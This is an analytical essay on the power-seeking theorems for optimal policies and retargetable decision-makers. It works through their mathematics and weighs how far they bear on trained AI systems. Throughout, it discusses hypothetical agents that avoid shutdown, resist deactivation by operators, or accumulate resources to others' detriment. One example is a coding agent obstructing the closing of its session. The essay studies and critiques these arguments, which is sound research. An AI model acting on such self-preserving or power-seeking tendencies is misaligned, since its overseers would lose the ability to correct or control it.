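# What power-seeking theorems for optimal policies can teach about trained AI systems: four accounts of learning from models

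## What are the power-seeking theorems, and how can a model teach us about real systems?

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about simple decision problems in which an agent moves from one situation to another and collects rewards. Given certain symmetries, most ways of assigning the rewards make it best for the agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best known of these results, for agents that choose perfectly, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a related result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which does not require perfect choice and covers a much wider class of decision procedures.

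The theorems bear on whether a capable system would resist human control when nobody designed it to, which is why researchers who study the risks of AI cite them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, points out that for humans to lose control of an AI system, it must have a propensity to use its dangerous capabilities as well as the capabilities themselves, and the theorems are about this propensity.

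The theorems are proven, so anyone who accepts their definitions has to accept their conclusions. But the large neural networks people worry about satisfy few of the assumptions. The 2019 theorems assume a finite list of situations and an agent that always knows which one it is in and never makes a mistake. An AI system that writes and runs code sees only part of its surroundings and often makes mistakes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only perfect choice in finite problems, though they "expect the key conclusions to generalize". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) is more cautious. It counts such results among the reasons to think future AI agents may hinder human control, but adds that real-world implications are "not straightforward" to draw, because most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal,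 while developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals.

So a proof about optimal policies serves as evidence about trained AI systems. Further proofs about optimal policies will not establish what, if anything, carries over to trained systems.

### A decision problem small enough to solve by hand

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP models choice using states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, plus a reward function.

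Suppose a delivery robot at a dock can either switch itself off or roll into a hallway. From the hallway it can enter a workshop or a library, and from either room it can come back out or stay where it is. That makes five *states*: dock, hallway, workshop, library and off. Off is a *terminal state*, which the robot can never leave. In the theorems, such a state often represents shutdown. Every action in this example has a certain result, but in general an MDP gives only the probability of each result, so the robot might aim for the workshop and end up in the library one time in ten.

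A *reward function* assigns each state a number, which the robot receives for every time step it spends there. Suppose the reward is 3 in the workshop, 1 when the robot is off, and 0 in every other state. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The robot has two actions in each of four states and no choice once it is off, so there are sixteen policies. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy receives more of the given reward.

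The optimal policy also depends on the *discount rate*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward counts for γ times as much if it arrives one step later, γ² times as much if it arrives two steps later, and so on. A γ close to 1 therefore means a patient agent, whereas in economics a high discount rate means an impatient one. If the robot switches off, it earns 1 at every step from the next one onwards, worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). If it heads for the workshop and stays, it earns 3 per step but starts a step later, worth 3γ²/(1 − γ). The workshop gives the larger total whenever γ is above one third. At γ = 0.9, the workshop is worth 24.3 and switching off is worth 9. At γ = 0.2, the workshop is worth 0.15 and switching off is worth 0.25, so the robot does better to switch off.

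If we swap two of the rewards, so that the off state gives 3 and the workshop gives 1, switching off is optimal at every discount rate between 0 and 1. The theorems compare how many swaps of this sort make each action optimal. The robot can end up in two rooms but only one off state, so at γ = 0.9, four of the six ways to assign the rewards 3, 1 and 0 to those three places make going to the hallway optimal.

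### What training does

Engineers train modern AI systems, usually by gradient descent, rather than solving for an optimal policy in this way. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters, runs the network on examples, and scores the outputs with a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The training program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process an enormous number of times. When the task is to predict text, a low loss means the network gave a high probability to the word that came next. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, and each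 adjustment makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

The word "reward" therefore has two meanings. In an MDP, the reward function defines which policy is best. In training, reward is a signal that changes the network's parameters. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward supplies gradients and so alters how the network generalises, but that this doesn't ensure the trained agent will keep maximising reward outside its training conditions.

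### The thesis the theorems were meant to sharpen

The idea behind the theorems is older than they are. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These drives include protecting themselves, acquiring resources, and protecting their utility functions (formal statements of what they value) against change. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some means would help an agent reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives Bostrom's list as self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more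 resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that many if not all of the proposed means are forms of power-seeking.

The delivery robot shows the appeal. Whichever room pays best, the robot has to be switched on to get there.

Others replied that the worry comes from imagining machines with human appetites. Turner and colleagues wrote their paper to clarify this dispute. If the tendency to seek power follows from the structure of a decision problem, it doesn't require human-like instincts.

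Bostrom's formulation, however, has a gap that affects what the theorems can be used to show. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in it. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain means would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. The second doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument that AI could end in catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue such means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

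In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, there is no gap between the first two claims, but only because an optimal policy is defined as one that earns the most reward from a single reward function. If an action serves the goal best, the agent takes it. A trained network isn't guaranteed to do this, so we need a separate argument to get from what would help the system to what it will do.

### Reasoning from a model to its target

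Scientists often study one thing to learn about another, such as a climate model to learn about the climate, or mice to learn about human disease. Philosophers call this surrogate reasoning, or surrogative reasoning, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) traces to Chris Swoyer in 1991. The real thing that a model is used to learn about is its *target system*, which here is an AI system trained by gradient descent.

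The reasoning has two steps. Someone first works out what is true in the model, then concludes that something similar is true, or might be true, of the target. A proof establishes the first step but gives no support to the second, so we can be certain of a theorem and still be unsure what it implies about real networks.

Announcing that the model represents the target is not enough for the second step either. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a diner who declares that a salt shaker stands for Madagascar. Even if the declaration succeeds, looking at the salt shaker will teach the diner nothing about the island. A model can also represent its target inaccurately, as J. J. Thomson's model of the atom did.

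Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World*, separates two parts of representation. Users choose what a model stands in for, but whether it resembles that target in the respects that matter depends on the target. Mäki calls a model a surrogate if its users care about this resemblance, and a substitute if they study the model with no concern for its connection to anything else. Mäki was writing about economics a decade before the theorems, but his test is easy to apply to them. Turner and colleagues say they expect future work to translate their theory from optimal policies to learned ones, so their MDPs are surrogates, though their resemblance to the target has yet to be established.

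Economists met this difficulty long before. Many of their models are plainly not descriptions of real markets or cities, and a standard example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a grid, gave each coin a preference for having at least a certain share of its own kind nearby, and let the dissatisfied ones move. The coins end up in separate blocks, even if none of them has a preference for segregation. Casini, in *Not-so-minimal Models*, dates the debate over whether such models can teach us about the real world to an article by the economist Robert Sugden. The debate has produced several answers, four of which matter here.

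Sugden (2001), in *Credible worlds*, argues that a model describes an imagined world, and that the more credible this world is as an account of what could have been true, the more confident we should be in drawing conclusions from it about the real one. Mäki thinks a model isolates one factor or mechanism by excluding everything else, much as a laboratory experiment does. Till Grüne-Yanoff, whose position Casini reports and disputes, thinks many economic models are *minimal*, meaning that they have no established resemblance to anything real but can still make someone less confident that a thing is impossible or necessary. The fourth account is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives when the model's assumptions vary. Sugden objects that this only compares models with one another, and Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009) defend it against his objection in *Incredible Worlds,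 Credible Results*.

These authors worked mainly on economics, though *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (Sugden 2009) also discusses some biology. Applying their accounts to theorems about AI is an extension for which they are not responsible.

### Four kinds of conclusion

Conclusions about real systems differ greatly in strength, so "What does the theorem show about real systems?" is too coarse a question to answer. Suppose a company has trained a coding agent by reinforcement learning to finish programming tasks, and the agent's operators can end its session at any moment.

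The most modest conclusion is a *possibility claim* that a trained system could come to keep its options open without being built to do so. The coding agent, for example, could come to obstruct the closing of its session although nobody trained it to. One real case would establish this claim, and it would not be refuted by a long run of well-behaved agents.

A *dependence claim* is a claim that the result depends on one assumption and not on another. The leading example is that the result depends on retargetability and not on optimality. A decision procedure is retargetable if permuting its parameter (shuffling which outcomes get which rewards, say) can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. For the coding agent, the claim would be that any tendency to keep its session open depends on whether a different reward in training would have led it to different outcomes, and not on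 whether it performs its tasks optimally.

A *mechanism claim* is the claim that what produces the result in the model is also at work in real training. In the model, the result arises because more of the possible reward functions favour staying on than favour shutdown. For the coding agent, the claim is that it resists the end of its session because training could have given it many different goals and an open session serves most of them. This could be false even if the agent does resist, since it might have picked up the behaviour from stories about robots in its training text.

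A *prediction* is a claim about what a particular system, or kind of system, will probably do, for example that the next version of this coding agent will probably try to keep its session open when an operator tries to close it. The theorems do not supply the probability that a prediction needs, because "most" in them refers to a count of permuted variants, each counted once regardless of how likely training is to produce it.

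The four do not build on one another in sequence. Someone could predict the coding agent's behaviour quite well from the record of earlier versions without knowing the mechanism behind it. A mechanism could also be real but too weak to show in behaviour, given everything else that training does.

Writers who cite the theorems draw different kinds of conclusions from them and seldom say which kind they intend. Turner and Tadepalli's abstract ends with a possibility claim, that retargetable training procedures "may" eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion section, predicting that agents maximising average reward would generally stop their designers from deactivating them if they physically could, though this prediction is about a hypothetical optimal agent. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, cites the 2019 result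 under a heading about why capable systems develop goals of self-preservation, and explaining what real systems do requires a claim about mechanism. Clark cites the same theorems to support his own argument but does not make a forecast. In his view, a result that gives the direction of an incentive without its size is not a prediction, and whether today's most capable trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable is still an open empirical question.

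## What do the theorems about optimal policies prove?

Turner and colleagues explain most of their results with one small environment of eight states. An agent at the start can go left, go right, or enter a terminal state, ∅, which represents shutdown. Going left takes it into a corridor that leads to two rooms, A and B. It can stay in A for ever or go back and forth between A and B, but it cannot stay in B. Going right takes it into a second corridor, which leads to rooms C and D, and there it can stay in either room or move between them. Once it has left the start, it cannot return. (The paper labels the states with arrows, but letters are easier to read.)

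The theorems concern what an optimal policy usually does in an environment before anyone has chosen the agent's reward function.

### Counting an agent's options

Turner and colleagues use visit distributions to count options without mentioning rewards. A *visit distribution* gives the time a policy spends in each state from a given starting point, with later visits discounted by γ just as later rewards are. An agent in room A has two of them. If it stays put, it makes 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), discounted visits to A, which is 2 when γ = 0.5. If it alternates between A and B, it makes 1/(1 − γ²) discounted visits to A and γ/(1 − γ²) to B, or about 1.33 and 0.67 at the same γ.

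A policy's value is the sum of the figures in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of its state. So the set of visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s) in the paper, contains everything about the environment that affects how well an agent can do from there.

An agent in ∅ has only one visit distribution. An agent in the left corridor has four, and an agent in the right corridor has six, because on the right it can also settle in the second room. Some of the six are never the single best choice, whatever the rewards are. For instance, going back and forth between C and D can't do better than the better of staying in C and staying in D. Turner and colleagues call these distributions *dominated* and exclude them from several of their results.

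### POWER

Philosophers disagree about what power is. Turner and colleagues adopt the view that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do on average if it might have any of many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The total value grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns it into something like a reward per step.

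Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent in ∅ gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so ∅ has POWER 1/2 at every discount rate. An agent in C can stay there or move to D and stay there, so it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

Room A is in between. Let a and b be the rewards of A and B. Staying in A is worth a per step, and alternating between B and A is worth (b + γa)/(1 + γ), which is better when b > a. The best policy is therefore worth (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ), which averages (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.611 at γ = 0.5. This average falls from nearly 2/3 for a very impatient agent towards 7/12, or 0.583, for a very patient one, because an agent that does best in B can be there only every other step.

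The left corridor has the same POWER as A, and the right corridor has the same POWER as C. An action *seeks more POWER* than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. With these rewards, going right seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than shutting down.

POWER hardly changes when a patient agent makes a move it can undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Large losses of POWER come from moves the agent cannot undo, and shutdown is the clearest case.

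The definition also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, which can give odd results. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an enormous number of actions and five final outcomes, two of which require one exact action each. They suggest measuring POWER relative to the policies an agent knows how to find. By that measure, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that acts at random has POWER 1/2, an agent that knows how to reach three of the outcomes has 3/4, and an agent that can reach all five has 5/6. The main theorems use the version that assumes perfect choice.

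### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

All these figures depend on the chosen distribution of rewards. If the agent is certain to be rewarded for being in ∅ and nowhere else, ∅ has more POWER than room C. Turner and colleagues wanted results that do not depend on this choice, so they looked at what happens when states swap rewards.

A permutation reassigns the same rewards to different states. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can make from it. If one of the eight states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight members, one for each place the 1 could be. Thorstad gives a richer example for the same environment, with a reward of 3 in ∅, 2 in each of A and B, 1 in each of C and D, and 0 elsewhere. An agent with these rewards shuts itself down. If ∅ and D exchange rewards, it goes right instead. This orbit has 1,680 members,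 one for each way to arrange the eight rewards.

The claim that something holds for "most" reward functions is a claim about every orbit. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two states. Then f₁ ≥most f₂ means that, in every orbit,

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, and the same definition applies to them. A single known reward function is the special case where the distribution puts all its weight on that function.

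Thorstad doesn't count the members of his orbit, but they can be counted by hand for an agent that maximises average reward in the long run. Shutdown is the only best outcome in 321 of the 1,680 arrangements, something else is better in 1,210, and the remaining 149 are ties. "Most" is therefore true here in its ordinary sense as well, but the definition requires much less. Equal numbers on both sides would satisfy it, and ties don't count. If every state has the same reward, the orbit has one member, that member is a tie, and the condition holds because 0 is at least 0. In general, it follows only that f₁ is at least as large as f₂ for at least half of the members of every orbit.

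Nor is "most" a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that we might expect people to specify some members of an orbit more often than others, though the count treats them alike. They return to this in their discussion. Someone with no other information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the conditions of the theorems, but we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit without bad incentives. (Whether counting tells us anything about the results of training is a question for later.)

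In one case, the count does become a probability. If the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit. An inequality that holds for "most" distributions must then hold for this one.

A second footnote concerns comparisons of three or more things. For most distributions ∅ has less POWER than A, and for most A has less than C, but they need not be the same distributions. It doesn't follow that most distributions put all three in that order.

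### Why more options win the count

One set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if exchanging some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. For example, exchanging A with C and B with D turns the two visit distributions available from A, staying put and alternating, into two of the three available from C. The third, moving to D and staying there, has no counterpart among those available from A.

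Proposition 6.6 is about states. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′), then at every discount rate

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

So C has at least as much POWER as A for most distributions, and not just for the uniform rewards used above.

Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Let a and a′ be two actions at state s, and suppose that the visit distributions of policies that take a contain a copy of those of policies that take a′. If a′ never leads back to s, then a tends to seek more POWER than a′. If no third kind of action at s leads to the states that lie beyond a and a′, then a also tends to be optimal:

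P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ)

P(s, a, γ) is the probability that some optimal policy takes action a when the reward function is drawn from the distribution. For a single reward function, this probability is either 1 or 0. Both conclusions hold for every γ from 0 to 1, and in this environment they apply to going right rather than left.

Suppose a reward function makes left better than right. The proof swaps the rewards of the two corridors, of A and C, and of B and D, so each path on the left trades values with a matching path on the right. Since the best left path used to beat every path on the right, right now beats left. The value of shutdown doesn't change, because the reward of ∅ stays where it was. The swap also turns different reward functions into different reward functions, so each member of an orbit that favours left can be paired with a different member of the same orbit that favours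 right. The members that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right.

The pairing doesn't work in the other direction, because staying in D has no counterpart on the left. Suppose one state has a reward of 0 and every other state has a reward of 1. The orbit has eight members. Right is better than left if the 0 is in the left corridor or in A, since an agent that goes left must eventually enter both. Left is better than right only if the 0 is in the right corridor, because an agent that goes right can stay in D if the 0 is in C, and in C if the 0 is in D. Right is therefore better for two members, left is better for one, and the other five are ties. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 when the larger set has an extra option that is the single best one for some reward function.

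In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner gave an everyday example. Before going to the grocery store, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift, or phone to say you hate them. After the second call you can still do everything you could have done after the first, except get the lift. Turner also called the condition of Proposition 6.9 "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". If one part of the environment doesn't fit exactly into the other, state for state and step for step, the proposition doesn't apply. The paper lists this as a problem for future work, along with whether the incentive is stronger when a million different exchanges would work in the proof instead of just one, since the definition of "most" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

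### Agents that care only about the long run

The conditions become much easier to meet if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1. Only the pattern the agent eventually settles into then affects its average reward. They describe each pattern by the share of time the agent spends in each state, and call this a *recurrent state distribution*, or RSD. Six RSDs are possible from the start of the small environment: always A, half A and half B, always C, always D, half C and half D, and always ∅.

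Theorem 6.13 compares sets of such patterns. Let X and Y be two sets of RSDs that the agent can reach from s. Suppose that X contains a copy of Y, and that no state used by a pattern in X or Y also appears in one of the other non-dominated patterns. Then

P(X, average) ≥most P(Y, average),

where P(X, average) is the probability that some pattern in X gives the highest average reward. The proof is again an exchange of rewards, and the second condition ensures that the exchange leaves every other pattern as it was.

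Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. Suppose x is a state in which the agent could remain for ever, and there is at least one other such state within reach. Then

P(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥most P(x, average).

If there are at least three such states, the reverse inequality fails. In the small environment, suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0. Avoiding ∅ is best in the four cases where the 1 is in A, B, C or D, and shutdown is best only when the 1 is in ∅. The other three cases are ties.

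The corollary concerns where an agent ends up, so for most states it implies little about the agent's route. A robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room will tend not to end up idling on that particular spot, but it may well cross it. An agent that enters a terminal state, however, has to stay there, so agents that tend not to end up in a terminal state must also tend not to enter it. This is how Turner and colleagues get from the corollary to shutdown. Their larger example is Pac-Man without its usual score. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns within reach. For most reward functions, it is best on average not to go left, even though most of these functions don't resemble the game's score.

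The example depends on different games ending in different states. In the paper they do, because the "game over" state shows the final position of the board. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same "game over" screen. Turner replied that an agent maximising average reward would then not necessarily tend to prefer survival. When all games end on the same screen, the time at which they end doesn't affect the long-run average. Turner agreed that average-reward agents are a poor model of that case, and suggested considering agents that discount the future only slightly.

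### Which result covers shutdown

So it matters whether the theorems also show that agents with γ below 1 tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports that they do. He reads Proposition 6.9 as entailing that, at any discount rate, going right tends to be optimal over going left, and going left over shutting down. He repeats this in the 2026 paper. He is correct about going right over going left, but the proposition doesn't entail that going left tends to be optimal over shutting down.

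Shutting down has a single visit distribution: one visit to the start, then ∅ for ever. The left side could contain a copy of it only if the agent could remain in the state one step to the left. That state is the corridor, where the agent can't remain, so the proposition doesn't cover left against shutdown. It doesn't cover right against shutdown either, because the right side also has a corridor.

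The inequality itself fails, though neither Thorstad nor Turner and colleagues work through the case. "Most" requires the inequality to hold in every orbit, so one counterexample refutes it. For going left against shutdown, a counterexample is the orbit with a single 0 and seven 1s. Shutdown is better than going left if the 0 is in the left corridor or in A, and going left is better only if the 0 is in ∅. The count is therefore two to one for shutdown, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. For going right against shutdown, a counterexample is the orbit with two 0s and six 1s. Of its 28 members, seven make shutdown optimal and going right not, and six make going right optimal and shutdown not.

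These counterexamples are narrow. They compare shutdown with one other action at a time, and in the orbit with a single 0, some alternative always does at least as well as shutting down. They also rely on long-run ties. With a 0 in the left corridor, shutting down and going left have the same long-run average, so the one bad step in the corridor decides between them. If every member of an orbit has a single best long-run pattern, an agent with γ close enough to 1 chooses as an average-reward maximiser would, and the corollary's count applies to it too. The required γ depends on the rewards, and no single value below 1 works for every orbit. Other orbits favour going left over shutdown at any discount rate, by three to one when one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0.

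The result about shutdown is Corollary 6.14, which holds for average reward. For an agent that maximizes average reward, Theorem 6.13 does support both of Thorstad's comparisons, right over left and left over shutdown. Turner and colleagues limit the claim about avoiding shutdown to policies that are optimal for average reward, and they leave the connection to values of γ just below 1 for future work. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that the original passage relies on Corollary 6.14, which he omits to spare his readers the mathematics. The slip doesn't help his case, since he is arguing against the theorems and credits them with more than they prove.

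### When seeking POWER is a detour

In the same environment, going left does tend to seek more POWER than shutting down at every discount rate. POWER leaves out the corridor's reward, and from the corridor the agent can go on to stay in A, which is as good as staying in ∅ once the rewards of A and ∅ are swapped. An optimal agent has to count the corridor's reward, so an action can tend to seek POWER without tending to be optimal.

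Turner and colleagues give a sharper example in an appendix to show that optimal policies don't seek POWER by definition. An agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three final outcomes, or north-east, to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3, because the extra outcome is worth having only when it is the best of the three.

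On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave the example of a device that can teleport you anywhere on Earth except one place. You could use a step to upgrade the device to reach that place too, which would give you a little more power. But for almost any destination you might have in mind, you would go straight there without upgrading it.

The two measures differ because POWER averages how well the agent could do across the reward functions, so an option that is rarely needed still adds to it. The probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best, not on how much better it is than the alternatives.

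If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal on average. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. For an agent that cares only about the long run, the choice between shutdown and either corridor is an example.

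### From POWER to power over people

In ordinary speech, worrying that an AI system will seek power means worrying that it will gain control over people. The small environment, however, contains no other agents, so nobody tries to shut the agent down, and it enters ∅ only if it chooses to. The corollary applies to a system that stops its operators from deactivating it only if the operators' attempt is part of how the environment behaves and the agent has an action that blocks the attempt.

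In their discussion, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to suggest, as an explicit conjecture, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

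Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe shifts its premise. It needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the theorems are most naturally read as supporting a different claim, that an agent whose goals would already disempower humanity is likely to resist being shut down. This would be a good answer to someone who says we could simply switch such an agent off, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to have such goals.

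The conjecture about resources would fill the gap if it were true, and Thorstad considers two arguments for it. One is that an agent might take as many resources as it can to keep its options open, both by widening its own choices and by preventing people from narrowing them. Thorstad replies with the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could also close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that values its options, as people do, might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

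The other way starts from POWER itself, and its difficulty lies in the definition. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so it could seek POWER in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Thorstad adds that an agent could even seek POWER by shutting itself down, provided it regards shutdown as best. This is consistent with the formula, since ∅ has the highest possible POWER when only ∅ carries a reward. He also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways in which people could be disempowered: AI systems could hold illegitimate power over them, people could lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or people could lose their influence on the decisions that shape civilisation. An agent that seeks POWER by shutting itself down disempowers nobody in any of these ways.

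The objection succeeds against anyone who takes the theorems as evidence that AI systems will want to disempower humanity, but it has less force against a more modest use of them. Thorstad's version of the shutdown claim concerns only agents that already have disastrous goals, whereas the corollary covers any agent that maximises average reward under the stated conditions, including one whose goals are slightly wrong. Designers might want to switch such an agent off to correct it. Turner and colleagues describe this situation, in which an agent has begun to misbehave and its designers can't deactivate it. That would be a real loss of control, though far from the end of human power. But the corollary applies to a real agent only if that agent meets its conditions, and Turner told AXRP that the paper alone shouldn't significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk, because it is about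 optimal policies and agents that can observe everything.

One agent's gain in power is also another's loss only in some situations. Turner and a student, Jacob Stavrianos, had some early results for games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. When no player could do better by changing strategy alone, the players' power also added up to that constant. Otherwise it added up to more. For example, two bad chess players each have the power to win because the other plays badly, and the surplus disappears as both improve. Filan pointed out that in much of life both sides can gain. If he invents the computer and sells you one, you can both do more than before. Turner still expected an AI system to gain power largely by taking it from people, because people already compete for power and have left few easy ways to get it. He had no formal result for games in which both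 sides can gain, and said he did not yet understand that case.

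## What does the extension to retargetable decision-makers add?

The theorems about optimal policies describe an agent that never makes a mistake. But their proofs work by swapping rewards, which also changes what many imperfect agents do. Turner and Tadepalli used this to prove a more general theorem. It covers any *retargetable* procedure, here meaning one in which permuting the parameter can move the choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

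The paper's first example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Pac-Man can die at once by walking into a ghost, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. A utility function (here, a reward function over endings) gives 10 to one ending, 5 to another and 0 to the third. The six ways to assign these values form one orbit. An agent that picks the ending with the highest utility dies in the two cases where the ghost has the 10 and survives in the other four.

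In each of the two cases where the agent dies, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry sends it to the cherry, and swapping those of the ghost and the apple sends it to the apple. The four resulting utility functions are all different, and they are exactly the four under which the agent survives.

### The conditions and the counting proof

Write θ for the parameter, and f(small | θ) and f(large | θ) for the probabilities that the procedure picks something from the smaller set (here, death) and from the larger set (the cherry or the apple). Under Definition 3.3, the procedure is *simply retargetable* from the smaller set to the larger if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

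if f(small | θ) > f(large | θ), then f(small | φ·θ) < f(large | φ·θ).

A single permutation turns every parameter that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So in every orbit, at least as many members favour the larger set as favour the smaller, which is what "most" meant in the earlier theorems.

Definition 3.5 asks for n permutations instead of one, and sets three conditions:

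1. Each permutation turns every member of the orbit that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger.
2. The resulting parameters are all ones that the analysis allows. (Someone might want to consider only plausible reward functions, for instance.)
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit, at least n times as many members favour the larger set as favour the smaller. To prove it, suppose that k members of an orbit favour the smaller set. The first permutation turns them into k members that favour the larger set, and these are distinct because a permutation can be undone. The second permutation produces another k members, and by the third condition none of them is among the first k. After n permutations there are n × k distinct members that favour the larger set.

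If b members of an orbit favour the larger set and a members favour the smaller one, then b is at least n × a. Ignoring ties, the share of every orbit that favours the larger set is b/(a + b), which is therefore at least n/(n + 1). In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, so the share is at least two thirds.

The theorem fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial procedure that chooses among the same three endings and picks death under three of six parameters. Either swap turns each of those three into a parameter that favours survival, so both permutations work. But the two swaps produce overlapping sets of parameters, so the count is three for survival and three for death instead of two to one.

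The theorem also shows that more exchanges give a stronger incentive, a question Turner and colleagues had left open. In their environment of eight states, an agent can stay for ever in any of three rooms besides ∅, so n is 3. An agent that maximises average reward therefore does at least as well by avoiding shutdown for at least three quarters of every orbit. This figure includes ties. In the orbit with 1,680 members, avoiding shutdown is strictly better for only 72%, and ties bring the share to 81%. Turner and Tadepalli think that in the full Pac-Man game, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

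With three or more sets of outcomes, however, comparing them by "most" parameter values may not produce a ranking. Suppose the parameter can be 1, 2 or 3, and a procedure ranks X above Y above Z at 1, Y above Z above X at 2, and Z above X above Y at 3. Then X ranks above Y at two of the three values, Y above Z at two, and Z above X at two.

### How many procedures qualify

The table gives the probability of death for five ways of choosing among the three endings. The maximiser picks the ending with the highest utility and the minimiser the one with the lowest. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each ending with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the ending's utility and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. A *satisficer* picks at random among the endings whose utility reaches a threshold. The random chooser ignores utility.

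| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Satisficer, threshold 3 | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0 | 1/3 |

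The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann-rational agent all favour survival in four cases and death in two, although the minimiser favours death in different cases from the other two agents. At temperatures above about 10.4, however, the Boltzmann-rational agent favours survival in all six cases.

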